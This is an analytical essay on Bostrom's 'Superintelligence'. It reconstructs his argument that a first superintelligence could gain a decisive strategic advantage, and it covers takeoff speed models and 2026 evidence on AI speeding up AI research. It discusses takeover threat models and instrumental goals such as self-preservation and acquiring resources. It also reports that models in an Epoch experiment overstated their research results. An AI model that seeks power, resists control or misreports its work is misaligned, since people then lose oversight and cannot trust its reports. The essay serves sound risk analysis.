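# Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014): how much power a superintelligence could gain in a connected world

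## What Bostrom argued in Superintelligence

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) is a book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. It covers how people might build machines that think far better than humans do, what such machines could do, and whether anyone could control them. Bostrom argues that such a machine could become very powerful and that humanity would probably get only one chance to set it up well. In the preface he compares our position with that of the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

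*Superintelligence* gave writers on long-term AI risk a common reference point. Before it appeared, they had discussed the subject mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books, as Brundage observed in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, and Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. Brundage considered it by far the best work on the subject so far, though he thought it left open whether one system could take over rapidly. He also thought many newspaper critics missed the point by listing the limits of existing AI, because Bostrom had not claimed that a breakthrough was close. Bostrom himself hedged a good deal, writing in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong." He added that he thought the alternatives were worse, above all the view that we can safely ignore the prospect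 of superintelligence for now.

### The intelligence explosion and the definition of superintelligence

The book's central mechanism, the intelligence explosion, goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Bostrom quotes the passage in his first chapter and remarks that the pioneers of AI expected machines to match human intelligence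 but mostly did not consider that machines might surpass it.

Good's "unquestionably" is stronger than his premises allow. A machine that can design a better machine might make only small or slow improvements, and if each round yields less than the one before, the series may level off. Bostrom writes more cautiously that self-improvement might continue long enough to cause an intelligence explosion "under some conditions". He also requires less of the first machine. Good's must already surpass every human at every intellectual task, while Bostrom's "seed AI", an AI capable of improving its own architecture, could start below human level in most respects, so long as it had a particular talent for programming and AI research.

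On page 22 of the first edition, Bostrom tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it is clever only at chess. The definition does not specify what the intellect runs on or whether it has conscious experience. Consciousness might matter a great deal morally, but it has little bearing on what a superintelligence could do.

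### Three forms and two kinds of reach

Bostrom distinguishes three ways an intellect could exceed ours. One is *speed superintelligence*, which can do all that a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. The simplest case is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer model of a particular human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since it could do nearly six years of thinking in five hours. At a million times, it could do a millennium of thinking in one working day. Physical events would not speed up with its thinking, so the world would seem almost frozen to such a mind. Bostrom imagines it watching a dropped teacup sink toward the carpet for hours. He therefore expects it to prefer digital objects and the information economy to working with physical objects.

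A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. It does best at problems that divide into parts which different workers can solve and check separately. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If at least one person in every ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have at least 700,000 of them alive at once. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) did not count corporations or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because they were too loosely integrated to be "intellects". By 2014 he had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, and accepted loosely integrated systems if they performed well enough.

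More people may not produce that performance. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, Phil Goetz pointed out that Europe in 1700 had a Newton among fewer than 200 million people, while a far larger modern population has not produced proportionally more geniuses. Using four lists of significant advances, he found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Goetz blamed the way science is organised, which he said leaves it unable to absorb most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. His count is informal, but on either explanation MegaEarth would make much less than a million times as many discoveries as we do. A machine collective might organise its science better, but the remaining discoveries would still be harder to make.

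The third form, *quality superintelligence*, is a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. It is the hardest form to picture because we know of no example, so Bostrom explains it by looking at minds that lack abilities most humans have. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than we do (a sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of ours), yet they cannot do most of what we can, so the difference must lie partly in how the brain is built. Some people cannot recognise a simple tune although their minds are otherwise mostly normal, which suggests that ordinary abilities depend on specialised circuits. There may then be other possible talents, as useful as language, that no human has. A quality superintelligence would surpass us in intelligence roughly as much as we surpass elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

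Bostrom's most useful distinction for the question of power is between a system's direct reach, which is what it can do with its present abilities, and its indirect reach, which adds what it could do after using those abilities to develop new ones. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach. Speed suits long chains of steps that must come one after another, numbers suit work that can be divided, and quality might solve problems that no amount of ordinary thought could. Their indirect reach is the same, because any one of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two. Present-day humanity also has the same indirect reach if it can eventually build a superintelligence of any form, but Bostrom expects that any of the three could create the others sooner than we could create the first.

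An AI with poor social skills but great skill at AI research might be able to give itself the social skills, so what a system cannot do on its first day is weak evidence about what it will be unable to do later. But gaining new abilities may take years of experiments and construction, during which other people and other systems can act too.

### The advantages of digital minds

Bostrom expects machines to far surpass humans because of ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software. He gives figures for the hardware comparisons.

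| Property | Human brain | Digital machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of elements | Neurons peak at about 200 Hz | A processor runs at about 2 GHz, ten million times faster |
| Internal signals | 120 metres per second or less | Up to the speed of light, 300 million metres per second |
| Number of elements | Somewhat under 100 billion neurons, within a skull | Expandable to warehouse size and beyond |
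| Storage | Four or five items in working memory; perhaps a billion bits in the long term | A cheap smartphone holds around a hundred times more than the long-term figure |
| Reliability and upkeep | Tires in hours, declines after decades, noisy components | No fatigue, precise components, room for millions of added sensors |

Signal speed also limits size. Suppose that any two parts of a brain must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds. A nerve signal at 120 metres per second covers 0.6 metres in the five milliseconds available each way, and a sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. For an electronic system Bostrom gives 6.1×10^17 cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet. (Light at full speed would allow about three times as much; his figure fits a signal at roughly 70% of that speed.)

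The factor of ten million compares a neuron's firing rate with a processor's clock speed. A machine would not necessarily think ten million times faster, because a neuron does more in one firing than a processor does in one tick. Bostrom granted in 2014 that the brain still compared favourably with digital computers in total computing power, although the largest supercomputers had entered the range of plausible estimates for the brain. His claim is about what hardware could eventually reach, since it was improving quickly, brains were not, and its physical limits are vastly higher.

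Bostrom gives fewer figures for the software advantages, but they may matter more for power. Engineers can edit a program and test the result, which is hard to do with a living brain. They can also copy it as often as the hardware allows, and each copy starts with everything the original knew, whereas a human child starts from nothing. Copies that share one goal, which Bostrom calls a "copy clan", would avoid much of the friction that slows human organisations. A billion copies could pool their memories at intervals, so that each knew what any of them had learned in the past hour. Bostrom notes that this requires a standard format for knowledge, so it would not work among first-generation brain emulations. The last advantage is that a machine could have new mental modules for engineering, programming or business strategy, comparable to the dedicated machinery in the brain that lets humans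 see effortlessly.

### The leverage argument

How much control over events can an agent get from the resources it starts with? Call this its *strategic leverage*. The phrase is not Bostrom's, and he does not set out his case in numbered steps, so the following order is a reconstruction:

1. Machines can come to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin.
2. The passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, which Bostrom calls the takeoff, may be fast.
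3. Greater cognitive ability converts into greater power over events.
4. Computer networks, people and markets let a system act on the world without a body or an industry of its own.
5. Limits of energy and materials do not prevent this.
6. No rival or defender keeps pace.

Therefore the first superintelligence could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

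Bostrom does not hold all six with equal confidence. He is surest that machines can far exceed us. In the chapter on the takeoff, he assumes this and considers only how quickly it would happen. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, was less sure. In remarks that Brundage quotes, he suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which human intelligence may face as well. Machines might then end up about as smart as people, but with quicker access to more knowledge. Bengio's hypothesis is mainly an argument against quality superintelligence, since a machine with only human-level insight could still run faster than a person and in many copies.

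Bostrom is more guarded about the speed of the takeoff. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, and a slow one would last decades or centuries. He does not rule out a slow one. In the surveys he cites, AI experts' median estimates were a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machines and a 75% chance within thirty. Bostrom gives a higher chance than they did that superintelligence would arrive soon after human-level machines. His reasons concern how much effort goes into improving a system and how hard the system is to improve.

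Bostrom first argues from human history that ability leads to power. Relatively small changes in our ancestors' brains, he says, led to language, technology and command of the planet. He then singles out six tasks, including hacking, social manipulation and economic production, all listed in *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group. An AI has a "superpower" at one of these tasks only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. A system could do a great deal of damage without meeting that standard.

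The premise about networks, people and markets draws on several of Bostrom's discussions, though he devotes no chapter to it. It needs to be a separate step because a mind with no channel to the outside world has no power over it, however clever it is. The premise about energy and materials also needs to be separate, because developing a technology takes physical work as well as invention. In 2003 Bostrom thought it likely that the first superintelligence would quickly develop any technology we can now foresee, including mature molecular manufacturing, which would build products with atomic precision, and weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". But somebody would still have to run the tests and build the factories, and faster thought may not shorten that work much.

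Whether rivals can keep up also depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, which makes the second premise more important than its place in the list suggests. If one project goes from human level to superintelligence in days, a competitor six months behind has no time to respond. If the transition takes twenty years, competitors can copy the leader's methods, hire its staff or steal its code, and the claim that nobody keeps pace would need a different argument.

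The philosopher Gregor Betz gave a shorter reconstruction in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017). He put nearly everything about power into a single premise, that a seed superintelligence would have both the cognitive and the physical means to take control of all the Earth's resources, including people. That is a fair summary of Bostrom's conclusion, but combining the two claims makes it hard to see where a reader disagrees, since they may accept the cognitive means and doubt the physical ones.

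### Why motives enter

Power is dangerous only in combination with some aim, so none of this yet gives a reason to fear such a system. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) presents two theses about the aims a superintelligence might have. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims would serve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Even a superintelligence that only wanted to count sand would therefore have some reason to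 gather power. Both theses are controversial, but the six premises do not depend on them, because the premises concern what a superintelligence would be able to do, which can be assessed without knowing what it would want.

### From 2003 to 2026

Bostrom had been working toward the argument for well over a decade before the book. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. The 2003 paper added that a superintelligence "may become unstoppably powerful" through its intellectual superiority and the technologies it could develop, and that the last stage of its emergence might take days rather than years. In a short 2009 essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote of an intelligence explosion within "weeks, hours". The book is more cautious. It replaces the single dramatic scenario with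 a range of takeoff speeds and drops the word "singularity", which Bostrom thought had gathered too many confused meanings. It also makes a weaker claim about dates, that superintelligence was somewhat likely to arrive this century.

Since the book came out, Bostrom has written more about how people should respond to the prospect of superintelligence than about whether it is real. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) still called superintelligence speculative, and asked which considerations deserve extra weight in policy if it comes. In 2025 he proposed a model of "open global investment", in which private companies would develop advanced AI and investors from around the world could own shares in them. The number of people who own part of a project matters a good deal if that project pulls far ahead of the others.

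Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for ordinary ageing, which is otherwise fatal. He finds that, if only the interests of people now alive count, even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting, and that under many assumptions the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This conclusion depends heavily on leaving out the future generations who would never exist after a catastrophe. The paper does not retract the leverage argument, since a system too weak to threaten humanity would probably also be too weak to stop ageing.

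## How fast machine intelligence could grow

In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how long the takeoff would last, meaning the transition from a machine of roughly human-level intelligence to superintelligence. This is a separate question from when the first human-level machine will arrive, so someone could think that machine is a century away and still expect the takeoff to last a week. Bostrom thinks the takeoff will probably be explosive, though he concedes that there is no historical precedent. The closest parallels are the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to centuries.

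Bostrom uses three levels of intelligence to describe the takeoff. It starts at the human baseline, the ability of a representative adult with the information and tools available in a developed country in 2014. The next level is the civilization baseline, the combined intellectual capability of all humanity at that date. The takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", which is vastly beyond the civilization baseline.

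### Why speed matters

A slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, would give people time to try one policy after another, train experts, negotiate treaties and build new institutions. In a moderate takeoff, over months or years, governments could use their existing institutions and security systems but would not have time to develop new ones. In a fast takeoff, over minutes, hours or days, people would have to rely on what they had already prepared. At best they might manage a simple act, which Bostrom compares to opening the "nuclear suitcase".

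Speed gives a system more strategic power because rivals have less time to catch up and governments have less time to respond. A plan that a government could defeat if it had a year may succeed if it takes only a week.

Even a much milder acceleration would strain human decision-making. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which Will MacAskill co-wrote for the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a quite different and far riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

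### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's model of the takeoff is a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by its quality, so a good researcher's hour counts for more than a poor one's. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. If it doubles, the same effort produces half the progress. Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative", because nobody has specified how to measure any of the three quantities. It is also close to a definition, since recalcitrance can be calculated by dividing effort by progress. The case for a fast takeoff therefore depends on his claims about how effort and recalcitrance would change.

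Recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, rises when people use up the easy improvements and falls when one improvement opens the way to others. A jigsaw puzzle shows both, since the edges are easy, the middle is hard and the last pieces are easy again. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance is high for most ways of making humans cleverer. A better diet helps little once people have enough to eat, and all the work on improving organisations and networks raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. He thinks recalcitrance could be low for a machine near human level, and he considers its algorithms, content and hardware separately.

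Algorithms are the hardest to judge. If programmers have everything ready except one key insight, finding it might take the machine from below human level to far above it. Or a general reasoning module might improve unnoticed because a specialised module still gives better answers. When the general module overtakes the specialised one, the whole system suddenly begins to improve. Bostrom also cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggests that the distance from a dull person to Einstein looks large to us but is tiny on a scale that includes mice, so a machine might cross it quickly. One participant in the online reading group on the book objected, in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, that the last two arguments explain only why observers might think improvement is harder than it is. In the participant's view, only the missing insight would make improvement easier,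 and a late discovery on that scale is rare in any technology.

Bostrom uses "content" to mean what a system knows. A machine that read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at a computer's speed, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. When human-level software arrives, enough computers may already exist to run vast numbers of copies at great speed, a situation called a *hardware overhang*. If the software first ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy its owners thousands of times as much computing power.

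The same reading group doubted that either resource would still be untapped. One member asked why a human-level machine that could read at enormous speed would not have already read most of the internet on its way to human level. Much as the group expected, developers have since trained language models on huge amounts of web text when the models could barely write coherently, and bought more hardware as the models improved. Bostrom had allowed for part of this, noting that if the first system already needed expensive supercomputers, it would be costly to expand. An overhang is also a one-off gain, so it could start a takeoff but not sustain it.

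A growing stock of computers might still produce a superintelligence without any jump. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), described such a case from the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. If a thousand copies of a human-level system multiplied tenfold each year, there would be 100 million after five years. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, argues that such a population could be a superintelligence even if no single copy ever surpassed human level. That would be a moderate takeoff, provided that chip factories and power stations could keep up.

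### The crossover and the two equations

Bostrom divides optimization power into the efforts of the system itself, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. At first the system contributes little. As it starts to look promising, investors and researchers join in. Eventually the system may contribute more than everyone else together, a point he calls the *crossover*. From then on, each gain in ability adds substantially to the effort going into the next gain.

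He illustrates this feedback with two equations. In the first, recalcitrance is a constant, k, and the system does all the work, with an effort equal to its own intelligence, I:

dI/dt = I/k, so I = A·e^(t/k)

Here A is the initial intelligence and t is time. Growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69k. If k is ten years, intelligence doubles about every seven years and the takeoff is slow. If k is ten seconds, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just over a minute. Bostrom thinks a doubling time of seconds is possible in some scenarios, but nobody has measured k.

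The second equation is the one that produces a mathematical singularity, and it takes four steps.

1. Before the crossover, outsiders supply a constant effort, c, and the system's capability doubles every 18 months. Bostrom considered this roughly in line with the past progress of hardware and software combined.
2. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as the system improves. Bostrom sets recalcitrance at 1/I, which gives dI/dt = cI. For a doubling time of 18 months, c must be about 0.039 per month.
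3. The system then adds its own effort, I, to that of the outsiders, so dI/dt = (c + I)I.
4. At the crossover, I equals c, so total effort is twice what it was. With t in months from that moment, the solution is I = c·2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18)).

At 18 months the denominator reaches zero and intelligence becomes infinite. The next table compares this path with what the outsiders' constant effort alone would have achieved.

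| Months after the crossover | Capability with self-improvement | Capability without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 8 | 1.8 |
| 17 | 25 | 1.9 |
| 17.9 | 260 | 2.0 |

After a year, the system's capability has less than quadrupled. It passes a thousand times its starting level less than a day before the end of month 18 (Bostrom gives 17.9 months, which is 17.97 rounded down). People watching this system would therefore see brisk but unremarkable progress for most of the period and then have a few weeks to react.

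No real machine could follow the curve to the end. The curve reaches infinity because recalcitrance keeps falling toward zero, which means improvements keep getting easier. But a computer has finite matter and energy, and physics limits how much information it can process with them. As designers approached those limits, they would find fewer improvements left to make, so recalcitrance would rise and the curve would flatten. Bostrom writes that the assumption of "constant" recalcitrance would fail at those limits or sooner, but the word "constant" looks like a slip, since recalcitrance falls in this example. If the physical limits are very high, the system could still grow a thousandfold before it came near them.

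Other assumptions give much slower growth. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system's extra effort only offsets the extra difficulty, and its intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows even as the machine becomes more intelligent. Bostrom offers the equations only as illustrations, and uses them to claim that feedback makes a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. That seems right, but it is weaker than his conclusion that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, which also depends on recalcitrance not rising steeply. The participant who criticised his three arguments about algorithms also wanted numbers for how much effort would grow and where the crossover lies. Many technologies attract more effort as they become promising, without any single project coming to rival the rest of the world.

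### Intelligence as one number

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single, well-defined quantity that can grow almost without limit. Processing speed and memory size are such quantities. But Davis wrote that we have no useful measure of intelligence across animals, and that neither speed nor memory seems to explain much of the difference between people. Yudkowsky's scale therefore does not show that the step from an ordinary person to Einstein would be quick. We know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities all people share. Running a machine ten times faster also does not let it solve anything new, since the slower machine could do the same work given ten times as long.

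Bostrom writes that the equations are "for illustration only", and a defender can give this answer to Davis's criticism. Davis expected this reply, but he thought that the argument depends heavily on the simplification and that without it there is much less reason to expect a quick rise to superintelligence.

Words like "explosive" mean little unless we specify what the scale of intelligence measures, as a puzzle from the reading group shows. Suppose one computer does twice as many calculations per second as another and can therefore forecast the weather a few days further ahead. We could call it twice as intelligent, or more intelligent by a few days. If every doubling of speed adds the same number of days, then exponential growth in speed is linear growth in forecasting range. The infinity at 18 months would appear on both scales.

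The best fix is to define I more narrowly, as the ability to do AI research. The feedback loop requires only that ability, and researchers can at least try to measure it. This answers much of Davis's objection to the equations. His point about speed is also weaker than it looks, because finishing in a tenth of the time can decide a contest. However, a steep rise in research ability would not prove an equal rise in persuasion, strategy or practical judgement, so claims about those abilities would need a separate argument.

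### Computing power as a limit on research

Narrowing the quantity to research ability also shows that the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. In the first equation, a machine that thinks twice as well improves itself twice as fast. But AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas by training models, so a million brilliant researchers sharing one small computer would mostly be waiting for results.

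Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Let C be computing power for experiments, L research effort (human or artificial) and Y the resulting research progress:

Y = [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number a is the weight on computing power. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, clever researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computers, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits how fast progress can get. In the table, computing power is fixed, both inputs have equal weight, and the starting rate of progress is 1.

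| Elasticity σ | Progress with 100 times the research effort | Progress with unlimited research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | no ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers could only double the pace of progress. At 0.8, they could speed it up sixteenfold, enough to fit a decade and a half of progress into a year. Past data may not show which figure is right, because laboratories have usually added researchers and computers together, leaving few cases where only one of them grew. One argument for easy substitution is that better researchers choose better experiments, run them on smaller models and write more efficient code. But some results appear only in full-sized models, which need large training runs however good the researchers are.

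MacAskill and his Forethought co-author estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5 times a year, while the cost of running a system of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together these trends allow the number of AI researchers to grow about 25 times a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. If AI and human research effort were equal at the start of a year, their total would be thirteen times as great by the end. They conclude that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

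Much of that growth depends on hardware. Larger training runs are one reason that running costs fall so fast, and the computing power used in those runs has been growing about 4.5 times a year. Better training algorithms add another factor of three a year, and improvements made after the main training run add perhaps three more. So if the world's stock of AI computers stopped growing, these figures would still imply growth of three to nine times a year, before counting any speed-up from the AI researchers themselves. That is very fast by the standards of human research. For a software explosion, AI researchers using existing computers would then have to find new algorithms faster than the remaining ones became harder to find. MacAskill and his co-author expect training efficiency and computing power together to improve about five times a year over the coming decade, down from more than ten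 times a year in the recent past.

### AI doing AI research

By 2026 there was evidence on how much AI contributes to its own improvement, but people interpreted it very differently. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop where some experts saw the growing use of AI in laboratories as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

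AI has progressed very fast on well-defined technical work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, more than ten doublings in four years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still rising quickly and had become harder to measure.

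Inventing something new is a harder test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave models a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a training technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen this solution, and the experiment tested whether they could find one as good. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The experiment covered only one problem, so the 15% is not a general measure of research ability.

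*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses a second experiment, which used two unpublished conference papers. Agents worked on each paper's central question with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and the papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. Two papers are also a small sample, but both studies suggest that the agents were better at running experiments than at deciding which ones were worth running.

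AI can speed up research without doing all of it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups used AI, the speed-up over working without it could be larger. But the task had an obvious measure of success, which much research lacks.

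The most direct evidence concerns whole laboratories. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the underlying figures. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought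 other causes had probably played a part in late 2025.

These numbers give a rough estimate of how close Anthropic is to Bostrom's crossover, which requires AI to supply more than half of the progress. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra unit, then AI supplies 0.8 of the two units, or 40%. With METR's high figure of three times the old rate, AI's share would be 53%, and with its low figure it would be 18%. The calculation ignores any help AI already gave in the earlier period and assumes that human and machine efforts add up, as they do in Bostrom's model. In practice they depend on each other, and without Anthropic's researchers, its models would probably not sustain 40% of the current progress.

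In October, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, that it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. Yet on November 29, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

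Both statements could be true. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much lower standard than Bostrom's crossover. If AI adds a lot of effort while the pace stays the same, Bostrom's equation implies that recalcitrance has risen too. In that case, AI might be a major reason progress has not slowed. The October report may also have missed a recent change, or Kavukcuoglu may have overstated AI's part, and an interview is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

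Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, and that it found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. This is only weak evidence against a very low elasticity of substitution, because Anthropic's researchers did not have a fixed stock of computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also stressed that METR had seen no strong diminishing returns, and wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that progress on the harder parts of research will come as easily as progress on the well-specified tasks that dominate the evidence, and the Epoch experiment is a reason to doubt this.

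A doubled pace of progress is still far from a fast takeoff. It is consistent with both the early part of a moderate takeoff and a temporary burst. METR considered the danger from Anthropic's July models low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Bostrom had warned that a moderate takeoff might be known only to a small group of insiders, leaving everyone else fewer months to respond.

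## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

The leverage argument's third premise is that greater cognitive ability brings greater power over events. The argument needs this premise because a machine could become superb at AI research and still have little influence on the world, if research skill did not help it achieve its goals. The premise is easy to accept without much thought because "smart" can describe both someone who solves hard problems and someone who usually gets their way.

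To test whether greater intelligence brings greater power, we need to distinguish three things. *Intelligence* here means skill at cognitive tasks, such as proving theorems, writing software or making plans. *Power over nature* is the ability to change the physical world, for example by curing a disease or moving a river. *Power over other agents* is the ability to use force, bargaining or persuasion to get an outcome that others would rather prevent.

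Intelligence, power over nature and power over other people don't always go together. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor and was buried in an unmarked pauper's grave. His work greatly increased human power over nature, but he had hardly any power over other people. Stalin was the opposite. Patel had once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, until someone pointed out that this would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. The definition also makes the claim that greater intelligence brings greater power true by definition, and therefore useless. We could not call a machine intelligent until we had seen it achieve its goals, so its talent for mathematics would be no reason to expect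 it to become powerful.

Bostrom assesses an AI by which strategically important tasks it can perform, rather than by its test scores. If we learned that some future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he remarks, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might only be a bundle of tricks for passing intelligence tests. Focusing on tasks makes the link between intelligence and power easier to assess. A system far better than everyone else at strategy and persuasion would unsurprisingly have power. It is harder to tell whether a machine that excels at science and programming would excel at those tasks too.

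### Absolute and relative ability

How much ability an agent needs depends on whether anyone is trying to stop it. To solve a natural problem, such as damming a river, it needs enough skill for the task, however skilled anyone else may be. If it faces an opponent who adapts, as burglars do when they study new locks, it needs more skill than the opponent has, or some other advantage to make up for having less.

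Bostrom first considers an agent with no opponents. He calls a world order with one effective decision-making agency at the highest level a *singleton*, and a singleton is "wise" if it is patient and careful about risks to its own survival and long-term future. A set of abilities passes the *wise-singleton sustainability threshold* if a wise singleton with those abilities and no intelligent opposition could eventually settle and rebuild much of the accessible universe. Above the threshold, extra ability makes little difference to where the agent ends up, because it can gradually acquire whatever it lacks.

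Bostrom thinks the threshold is low enough that humanity's present abilities already meet it. A united and patient humanity could postpone dangerous technologies and spend as long as it liked improving its education and decision-making before going further. He suggests that our ancestors passed the threshold twenty thousand years ago with stone axes, bone tools and fire, though he admits that this is an odd thing to say of people who had no prospect of forming a singleton. On this view, humanity lacks unity and patience, and does not strictly need greater intelligence.

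So a system without opponents would not need to be superintelligent to eventually become enormously powerful. But a real AI would start among eight billion people, their governments and other AI systems, and we could tell little from its absolute ability about whether it could prevail against them. Suppose an AI is ten times as good as an unaided person at breaking into computers. If the defenders have tools that make them nine times as good, the AI has only a slight edge. Bostrom accepts that relative ability matters, and this is his main reason for caring about the speed of the takeoff, since a fast one leaves the AI's rivals further behind.

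### The comparison with other apes

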